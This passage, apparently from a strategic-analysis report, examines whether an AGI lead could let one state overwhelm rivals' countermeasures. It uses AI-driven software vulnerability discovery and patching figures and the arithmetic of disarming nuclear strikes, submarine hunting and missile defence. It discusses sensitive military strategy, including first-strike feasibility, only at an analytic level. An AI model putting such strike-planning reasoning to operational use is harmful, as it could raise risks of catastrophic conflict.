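The model assumes that every countermeasure works completely from the day it enters service, though many real ones only reduce a weapon's effect and some need months of practice. It also assumes that weapons arrive at regular intervals. If they arrived at random with the same average interval, some windows would overlap and some gaps would be longer, so the share in the second row of the table would fall from 100 percent to about 66 percent.

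Finally, the lagging side in this model only reacts. A real one would also build weapons of its own, which the leading side would have to counter.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

How quickly the lagging side can devise a countermeasure depends partly on how far behind its AI stays. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the flaw Kokotajlo later found in the 2019 argument came from confusing a lead counted in ideas with one measured in calendar time.

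The review compares two rivals to identical cars accelerating along a ramp onto a motorway. Suppose the second car starts three seconds after the first and both accelerate at 3 metres per second every second. The cars are about 22 metres apart four seconds after the first one starts, and about 77 metres apart after ten seconds. The distance keeps growing, but the second car always passes each point three seconds after the first.

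The same thing happens if all projects keep their discoveries secret. The leader has more ideas to build on, so it finds new ones faster and its lead in ideas grows, but its rival still reaches each stage the same number of months later.

Progress that both sides share can shorten the lagging side's delay, even if the leader's advantage grows. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres apart, so the second is three seconds behind. A tailwind then takes both to 30 metres per second at the same moment. They are still 30 metres apart, but the second car is only one second behind. Even if the first car's engine had widened the gap to 36 metres, the delay would be 1.2 seconds.

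In the review's example, the leading project makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research. Its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Public AI models that rivals can distil help them keep up in the same way.

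In the 60-month example, testing, production and fielding take 24 months after the research, so a factory-built weapon that enters service today was designed with AI that is at least two years old. If the lagging side's AI is only one year behind, its engineers can study the weapon with better AI than its designers had. The leading side can still use its newest AI to plan how to use the weapon and to update its software, so the lagging side benefits most where the hardware itself has a weakness.

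Kokotajlo kept part of the 2019 argument. The review still holds that leads of four months to three years are reasonably common and would probably be decisive if AI sped up progress as much as Kokotajlo assumed. It also suggests that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. In a reply to a reader, Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past, because spying and leaks might not keep pace. If the leading projects stopped publishing and prevented leaks, their rivals would benefit much less from their work.

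Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". On any given day of battle, the lead in ideas probably matters more, because it determines how different the two sides' weapons can be. The lead in time limits how long that difference lasts. If progress were very fast, a three-month lead could include enough new ideas to win a war, but the leading side would have only three months to turn them into weapons and fight the war. Few weapons other than software could reach the troops that quickly.

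## Software security as a cycle already accelerated by AI

Weapons programmes need test ranges and factories, which limit how much AI can shorten them. Software security follows a similar cycle with few of those limits. Attackers look for flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an intruder do something the program should prevent, and defenders try to remove them. A repair may be a few changed lines of code, which can be copied at almost no cost. AI has already sped up much of this work, so software offers the best available evidence of how an action-reaction cycle changes when research gets much faster and nothing physical has to be built.

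### From discovery to installation

When well-meaning researchers find a flaw, they normally report it privately to the program's maintainers, who check the report, then write and release a repair, or patch. The flaw usually also gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch, and many test it first in case it causes problems for other software.

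Attackers can find flaws themselves or wait for someone to publish one. Once a flaw is published, attackers know what to look for and race to exploit it before defenders install the patch. The patch is the countermeasure, and it is in service at useful scale only when most of the exposed computers have it. If that happens before anyone attacks, the response time is zero.

### The stages AI has sped up

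AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws the most. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025.

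The later stages have not kept up. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in important software. The company publishes running totals of reports and patches for open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November totals come from Anthropic (2026).

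| Stage | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month between May and November, while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched ones still rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At about 100 patches a month, clearing that backlog would take almost four years.

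*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a less favourable count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), 217 is the number of flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found with Mythos in their own products and repaired quietly.

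### Why repair is slower

People still have to check most findings, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November. They confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed as real, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers don't consider worth repairing.

In October Anthropic began offering a scanner that lets maintainers request unchecked findings. This removed a bottleneck at Anthropic but left maintainers to review the findings themselves. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor, and nine were still waiting for a decision.

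In response, the curl project has since 26 October accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and repair them (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Attackers can read the reports too, so the project has given up some secrecy to gain speed.

AI could also write the patches, but complex flaws are difficult to repair properly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches did. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The research began in May 2026 and used unusually complex flaws, so it provides little evidence about newer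 models or simple repairs.

Large companies can repair flaws much faster than volunteers. Microsoft patched nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times its normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft attributes the number of discoveries to language models. But these large batches leave its customers with more testing to do.

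Installing patches may now be the slowest stage. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. A US government directive issued in June gives federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. If attackers start using a flaw a week after publication, an organisation that patches in three days isn't exposed, but one that takes three months is exposed for about 12 weeks, and better AI for finding flaws wouldn't shorten that time.

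These figures support the proponents' claim that a leading side could find weaknesses faster than its rival could remove them. Claude found a possible flaw every 14 minutes on average over the year to November. In the R/T model, T would then be minutes, while R would still be weeks or months.

### How many flaws attackers use

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026, and another count put the total at 97,664. Both are more than double the 48,150 published in 2025. According to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), VulnCheck says researchers used AI to find most of the 2026 flaws. The increase matters less if attackers ignore most of the new flaws.

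The exploited share was steady at about 1.4 percent, compared with 2.7 percent in late 2023. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) defines this share as the number of flaws newly added to its list of those used in real attacks, divided by the number published in the same period. Many of the flaws added to the list are years old, so the ratio doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers had used about 1 percent of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year.

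Skeptics can cite the 1.4 percent figure to argue that faster discovery hasn't made attacks proportionally more common. There is also no sign that AI finds unusually dangerous flaws. VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent.

But because the total is growing, a steady share of it still means more attacks. VulnCheck's list gained 1,363 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025. VulnCheck had counted only 495 by the end of June, so unless it changed how it counts, the monthly rate has more than doubled since then. The US government's shorter list grew at a similar rate over the year, with 324 additions by 27 November compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

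The ratio may also be low for reasons unrelated to defence. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, does not divide one count by the other because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without adding danger. It counted 57,883 published flaws in the first eight months of 2026. About two fifths of the mid-November total had therefore been public for less than 80 days, the median time VulnCheck found between publication and known exploitation. Attackers may not yet have had time to exploit many of them.

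Attackers also don't need many flaws, since criminals who can still break in through an old one have little reason to learn a new one. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. A low share of exploited flaws therefore doesn't show that defenders are repairing the rest in time.

### How soon attacks begin

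Estimates of the time to exploitation range from days to months. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) uses attacks recorded on servers that run CrowdSec's software, and *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses the US government's list.

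| Source | Flaws covered | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026 | Within a week for 71% |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Within a day for 36%, within a week for 63% |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws added to its list in early 2026 | Median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Heaton | 1,732 flaws on the US government's list | Median of 242 days, over a year for 45% |

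Much of the difference arises because CrowdSec records the first attempts against its users' servers, whether or not they succeed, while the government's list requires confirmation, which may come long after the first attack.

The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80 suggests that attackers have become faster, but its other figures don't clearly support this. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in earlier years. The share that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent. The increase in new flaws may explain some of the fall in the median. When more of the available flaws are new, the typical exploited flaw will be newer even if attackers work no faster.

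### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing tries to reverse the usual order of moves by giving defenders a powerful model before attackers have one as good. Defenders can then find a flaw, patch it and install the patch before anyone exploits the flaw. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic combined Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers of access. VulnCheck sharply criticises Glasswing's results but thinks that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

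A head start helps only if it is longer than the time defenders need to patch a flaw and install the patch everywhere. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have an equal one. If patching and installation take nine months, attackers have three months to use the flaw. In Anthropic's ledger, maintainers had not patched 88 percent of the reported flaws by November, seven months after Glasswing began. Many of the reports were recent, and some described minor flaws, but for the rest the head start may be too short.

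Someone else can also find a flaw while it waits for repair. According to VulnCheck, a team called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. The roughly 1,650 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates don't show how often outsiders find the same flaws, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign that others are finding flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

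### How weapons differ

Software defenders can examine the same code as attackers. A bank with a good enough model can search its own programs for every flaw an intruder might use, and a correct patch removes a flaw completely. An army can also look for its own weaknesses, but it can't take apart a weapon that its rival has not yet revealed. It also can't always remove the weaknesses it finds, since an aircraft always reflects some radar energy and a running truck engine always gives off heat.

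Software countermeasures are also unusually easy to deliver, since engineers can send one patch to millions of computers. If even installing a patch typically takes three months, a lagging side that has to manufacture its countermeasure will probably take longer. But new weapons take longer to build than new software attacks, so the leading side would be slower too.

Anthropic chose to give defenders early access, but a government leading in weapons research would not give its best model to a rival. It could use the model to repair its own software while keeping a secret collection of flaws in its rival's. Criminals tend to use a flaw while it is profitable, but a state might save hundreds for the first day of a war. Published lists of exploited flaws would reveal little about such a collection, because they include only flaws used in attacks that somebody noticed.

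Flaws in ordinary internet software are also a poor guide to how vulnerable the most important military systems are, because armed forces keep some of these systems, including some that control nuclear weapons, off outside networks.

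## Nuclear forces as the hardest test

A state that wanted to use AGI to escape nuclear deterrence would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's second-strike force at once, in an attack it had never practised. Even a few surviving weapons might make the attack a disaster, and nuclear states have spent decades preparing for such an attack. If a lead in AI could overcome countermeasures here, it could probably overcome them in most conventional contests too. Otherwise, the leading side might still win conventional wars but would have to limit its demands on a nuclear rival.

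Nuclear forces are also a hard case for skeptics. They cannot just show that submarines and missile trucks have usually stayed hidden, because a leading side might need only one period of exposure if it recognised it and was willing to attack.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could destroy every weapon before launch (which strategists call a splendid first strike), disable the communications leaders need to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods, using missile defence against whatever the first strike missed.

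### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, and missing one does not make missing another more likely. The chance of destroying all n targets is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 82 percent for 20 targets and 37 percent for 100.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 20 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
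| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 targets, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance against each. At 99 percent each, one target survives on average. Which one survives matters a great deal, because a missile truck carries a single missile, while Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The attacker would also struggle to find out how reliable its weapons were. To be 95 percent confident that they failed no more than once in 2,000 attempts, it would need about 6,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. It could practise some parts of the attack, such as following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but it could not rehearse destroying them all at the same moment. Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a real attack.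 A simulated network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which is a closely guarded secret.

### Correlated failures

These calculations assume independent failures, but real failures often share a cause. In an extreme case, a hidden flaw has a 1 percent chance of making the whole attack fail, and otherwise every weapon works. Each target still has a 99 percent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 37 percent to 99 percent. If the attack does fail, the result is much worse for the attacker than with independent failures, because all 100 targets survive.

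Correlation therefore helps an attacker who is willing to gamble and can estimate the risk of a shared flaw. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has a decoy that fools every sensor, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 percent, however many missiles it adds.

The defender's weapons can share flaws too. Submarines of the same design make similar sounds, so a method that finds one may find them all. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of nuclear force. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of eliminating each of the submarine, truck and silo forces, and the three chances are independent, its chance of eliminating all three is 73 percent. Britain has only submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would threaten its deterrent much more than Russia's.

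### How navies hunt submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mainly search for submarines by sound. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why finding them remains difficult even with good sensors. Suppose a navy can sweep a patrol area once in 10 days. It will find a stationary submarine, but a moving one may move into water the navy has already searched. If the submarine moves at random, the chance of finding it within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/10), so the navy needs about 30 days for a 95 percent chance and 46 days for a 99 percent chance. It must also track each submarine it finds while it searches for the others.

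False alarms add to the difficulty, because the software has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a noise is a submarine. If it makes a million decisions an hour and raises a false alarm once in 100,000, operators get 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps a dozen submarines. Less sensitive software raises fewer false alarms but misses more submarines. AI could improve this trade-off, but Stefanick notes that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. Better sensors might prevent that, but a more intelligent program using the same data might not.

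### The Cold War window

Geography helped the US Navy track Soviet missile submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Because early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, many of the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten American cities. Pimpale describes how the US Navy listened for the submarines with microphones on the seabed, then sent aircraft and attack submarines to find their exact positions.

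Longer-range missiles later let the Soviet navy keep its submarines in "bastions", waters near home that its ships and aircraft could defend. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

The window closed as submarines became quieter. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis. Stefanick thinks the newest Russian ones may be nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to send after them, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

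This case is strong evidence against the assumption that nuclear powers always adapt promptly. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to protect its submarines, yet many of them may have been exposed for up to two decades. But it also had missiles on land, and Winter-Levy says the American advantage never made a splendid first strike possible. Pimpale thinks the United States came closer. A secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States would still have had to destroy the submarines at the same time.

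### The next 20 years

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable "over the next 20 years and beyond", partly because a navy can install new sensors more easily in its own waters than in an enemy's. If the sensors in a bastion are three times as likely to detect an intruder in any given hour as the intruder is to detect a missile submarine, they will detect the intruder first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a possible pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". A simple decoy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

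American submarines hide in the open ocean. An enemy would need a vast network of sensors to watch it all, and Stefanick thinks the United States would have ample warning to prepare jamming and decoys. Underwater drones could do some of the searching, but most lack a submarine's endurance, and they risk revealing themselves when they communicate.

The political scientist Eli Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), judging it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors and satellites, only AI that processes the sounds picked up by passive sonar improved detection, and it did so gradually.

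Both forecasts are good evidence that known technologies are not about to make the oceans transparent, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. Stefanick assumes that sensing will improve in parallel on both sides. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about the overall direction of technology but expects a large AI lead to benefit one side much more than the other.

The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century of progress at the old pace. Before the last of the 12 submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

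The example shows why a submarine built to last for decades is a risky investment when research speeds up, but it does not show that anyone would find the submarine. Even a century of progress might yield little if ocean noise is the main obstacle, and a new sensor would still have to be near its target. Faster research could also improve decoys and help crews change where and how they patrol. Building new submarines would take much longer, at least five to seven years by Pimpale's estimate, even if AI did nearly all the design work.

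### Mobile launchers

Trucks are easier to find than submarines because satellites can see them. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where a satellite saw it half an hour ago, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the image is three minutes old, the area shrinks to about 28 square kilometres. Roads and terrain usually make these areas smaller. Driving faster, one of Winter-Levy's simple countermeasures, could help a lot because doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area in either case.

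Pimpale describes the likely sequence of moves. When few radar satellites are overhead, missile-truck crews can drive during the gaps in coverage. An attacker can close the gaps by launching more satellites. The defender can then cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block ordinary cameras. If the attacker develops a way to detect exhaust fumes through the cloth, the defender can seal the covered roads or run the trucks on electricity. Decoys remain useful throughout, because a sensor that detects a heavy truck may not reveal whether it carries a missile.

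The early countermeasures are cheap, and Pimpale thinks a state could put them in place within months. The later ones are expensive. A state that ended up with sealed tunnels might save its trucks, but the attacker would have made it turn a cheap force that could use ordinary roads into an expensive one confined to fixed sites.

Pimpale also thinks that states could build the satellites without any lead in AI, and the United States plans to launch the first of a new generation in 2028. Russia and China therefore have a reason to start hiding their trucks better before AGI exists. In peacetime they keep the trucks in garrisons at known locations, so an attacker that achieved complete surprise would not have to search for them. Decoys and netting help only if the trucks leave their garrisons in time.

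### Missile defence

An attacker launching missiles has the advantage over a defender trying to intercept them, as the United States concluded in the 1960s. After scaling back its plans several times, it opened a single site to protect missile silos. Congress voted to stop funding the site in 1975, the year it became fully operational.

The current American system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors. Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 96 percent if their failures are independent. At that rate, 11 warheads would use up all the interceptors, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 percent. One surviving submarine could launch many more warheads than that.

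AI could help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys. The other side could respond with better decoys, more warheads or missiles that manoeuvre. It could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead to a coastal city, and Winter-Levy notes that a state might smuggle a bomb into enemy territory. These methods may be less reliable than missiles, but a state with a perfect missile shield would have to consider them before assuming it could attack safely.

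### Pimpale's case for a cheaper first strike

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. With the AI that Pimpale expects by the mid-2030s, the leading side could afford large satellite networks, fleets of underwater drones and thousands of interceptors. No single system would have to work perfectly, because missile defence could stop a small number of surviving missiles.

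In Pimpale's example, cutting an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 would invert the cost-exchange ratio against a $1 million missile. For a real interceptor, Pimpale forecasts a smaller proportional drop, from $70 million to about $3 million. A more efficient manufacturer could cut the price roughly fourfold without AI, and AI would account for the remaining reduction of about sixfold.

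That would still make a much larger defence affordable. Pimpale thinks improved interceptors could probably stop 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads. At the current success rate, a 95 percent chance of stopping them all would take 11 interceptors per warhead, or 3,520 altogether. They would cost $246 billion at today's price and about $11 billion at Pimpale's. Silos at $21 million each would add $74 billion unless several interceptors shared one, and AI would do little to make the concrete cheaper. The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the other ten aimed at the same warhead.

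Even an interceptor costing $100,000 might not be cheap enough. If a $1 million missile releases eight warheads and the leading side fires four interceptors at each warhead, it spends $3.2 million to stop the missile. But if a first strike has already destroyed nine missiles out of ten, the lagging side has to buy ten missiles, at a cost of $10 million, for each one it can launch. The leading side then spends only 32 cents on interceptors for each dollar its rival spends on missiles, plus the cost of the first strike. Cheap interceptors are therefore much more useful to a side that can already find most of its rival's weapons.

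Pimpale also proposes shooting missiles down soon after launch, before they release their warheads. This would take about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, at an estimated total cost of $20 billion. Only those near the launch site could reach a missile in time, so a submarine that fired ten or more in quick succession might exhaust them.

### Time and warning

Pimpale estimates that a leading state could break out, or gain the ability to disarm its rival, in two to five years, with surveillance of the oceans taking two to four years and effective missile defence three to five. Since Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the plan, three years seems a more consistent minimum than two. Pimpale is also unsure how much AI would help with mass production, which depends on practical knowledge that factory workers often don't write down.

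The AI lead would have to remain useful throughout those years. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. If that gap stayed the same and construction took three years, China would have AI at least as good as the American AI at the start for the last 29 months, and could use it to study the new systems and develop countermeasures. Pimpale expects that greater secrecy and AI's contribution to its own development could widen the gap. The forecast therefore depends on the lead growing or starting out much larger than seven months.

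Construction would also warn the lagging side. A state might disguise some surveillance satellites, but Pimpale accepts that it could not hide a large missile defence system. When the United States placed a much smaller system in South Korea to defend against North Korea, China protested because the system might help American forces tell Chinese warheads from decoys.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But under the plan, the leading side would first spend years visibly building missile defences, which would give its rival a good reason to send more trucks onto the roads and more submarines to sea.

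The lagging side could also build more missiles. Pimpale thinks this would work at first but become too expensive if the leading side's costs kept falling. The lagging side could seek a treaty, but the leading side would have little reason to accept limits without large concessions. It could also try to slow its rival's AI programme, but sabotage might be too late once a capable AI existed.

Pimpale makes a good case that a large AI lead could weaken deterrence by making expensive military systems affordable. The case for a reliable disarming strike is much weaker, because the leading side would need better surveillance, mass production and missile defence before its rival finished adapting. Pimpale acknowledges that such a strike might never become fully reliable.

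### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's answer

Winter-Levy and Lalwani grant that AI would help an attacker find submarines and trucks. They expect deterrence to survive because the attacker has to be almost certain that it can defeat every kind of nuclear force, while the defender only has to create enough doubt to prevent an attack. The defender can often do this without equally advanced technology. Geist's work on military deception supports this point, since an attacker whose system appeared to have found every launcher could still have been deceived.

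Lalwani asks listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast to imagine telling a president that an AI knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk the country's cities on an attack that nobody had ever tried. Leaders might also refuse to attack for moral or political reasons, as they did during the atomic monopoly. Pimpale replies that greater accuracy would allow smaller warheads, which might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant.

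Disabling the rival's communications would not necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, to be opened if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. A cyberattack might still delay a response long enough to help the rest of the strike, and Winter-Levy considers this the most uncertain part of the problem.

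If second-strike forces survive, an enormous economic advantage might not give the leading side much control over its rival. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success forcing it to give way on issues it cares about. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run greater risks.

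Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", and Winter-Levy concedes that it could make windows of vulnerability more dangerous. Winter-Levy still expects physics and slow institutions to hold the attacker back, but slow institutions could also delay the defender.

### Whether limiting damage counts as success

How nearly perfect the leading side's strike must be depends on how much retaliation that side would accept. Many academics think a strike that isn't nearly perfect is almost worthless. If AI enabled the United States to destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States.

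US policy has long followed a different approach, called damage limitation. Its supporters think it is worth being able to destroy many of an enemy's weapons even if some survive, because they see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also argue that this ability makes a state's threats more credible, which could help it deter its enemies.

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them. If missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining 15, an average of 1.5 get through, and the chance that none does is 21 percent. Someone who requires complete protection would call this a failure, while a supporter of damage limitation might call it a great improvement on facing all 300.

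Better AI can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much damage a government would find unacceptable. Winter-Levy calls it a political question whose answer depends on the leaders and what is at stake. The answer also affects what each side of the AGI debate has to prove. If damage limitation is enough, proponents don't need to show that AGI could find every submarine, and skeptics would have to show that enough weapons would survive to deter a leader who was prepared to lose a city.

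### Dangers of protecting the deterrent

Measures that protect a second-strike force can make nuclear war more likely in other ways. Delegating launch authority, for example, risks a mistaken launch. Submarines and trucks that communicate less are harder to find, but their crews may be slower to learn that an alarm was false. Destroying a rival's satellites could help trucks hide in a crisis, but Lalwani warns that this would be highly provocative.

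A state that feared for its missile silos might also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles as soon as sensors indicated an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. This would make a disarming strike harder, but leaders would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. If the policy carried a 1 percent chance of an accidental war each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 18 percent.

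Pimpale expects governments to start taking such risks well before anyone has built the systems for a disarming strike, because the belief that a rival might soon have them would be enough to make governments act. Winter-Levy, who thinks deterrence will probably survive, also worries about the arms race and mistrust that could result. Successful countermeasures could therefore deny the leading side a decisive strategic advantage and still leave both countries in greater danger of nuclear war.

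## How the two speeds could be measured

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, says that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the technology itself. Much of the dispute over countermeasures depends on three quantities that governments could measure before a war. The first is the calendar time from a weapon's concept to its fielding, which, together with the number of programmes under way, determines the interval T between useful upgrades. The others are the response time R and the share g of new weapons that existing countermeasures stop.

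By the earlier arithmetic, the lagging side faces an average of R(1 − g)/T uncountered weapons. If R is between 6 and 12 months, T is between 3 and 6 months, and g is between 30 and 80 percent, the average could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8. At 0.2, the lagging side would face no uncountered weapons most of the time, while at 2.8 it would face at least one almost constantly, so guesses this loose are compatible with either view.

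### Acquisition records

GAO's audits already show when major US programmes start and deliver. To estimate AI's effect, auditors would also need to know how much AI each programme used and when it passed earlier milestones, such as design approval and the first live test. A programme that starts now may not deliver anything for 12 years, so the first evidence would have to come from those early milestones.

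Comparing programmes that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly could mislead, because well-run programmes may both work faster and adopt new tools sooner. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by giving AI tools to some programme offices, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Drone and missile upgrades would suit such a trial better than submarine programmes, since there are more of them and they finish sooner.

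If design took a third of the usual time but weapons reached troops no earlier, that would support skeptics who expect testing and production to limit the overall pace. If whole programmes took half as long, proponents would have good evidence for the first part of their argument, but they would still need to show that countermeasures hadn't sped up just as much.

Prices may provide earlier evidence. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in hardware costs, which would lower prices by about 23 percent a year if it were steady from 2026 to 2035. Pimpale attributes the high price of star trackers mainly to research and qualification testing, whose costs manufacturers can spread over only a few units, so star tracker prices should be among the first to fall if AI is making engineering cheaper. But a slow start wouldn't refute the forecast, because most of the savings might come late, once AI could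 do more of the work.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to measurement because public audits can't describe classified programmes, which may use the best AI. Even unclassified evidence can be hard to use. *Circuit Mind Study Finds AI Automation Driving Measurable Gains in Circuit Design* (Cox, 2026) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory has assessed an AI tool for designing circuits, but repeats the vendor's claim of "measurable gains" without giving any figures.

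### Controlled trials of engineering work

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the effect of good management, and researchers have run several on work that resembles parts of weapons development. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested a tool made by their employer, the design software company Figma. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports two trials with programmers. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of staff who weren't robotics experts spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later reran most of the same work with a newer model working alone, but this was not a randomised trial.

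| Study | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | 50 designers and 50 product managers | Three digital design tasks | About 20% less time with AI |
| METR, early 2025 | Experienced programmers | Tasks from their own projects | 19% more time with AI |
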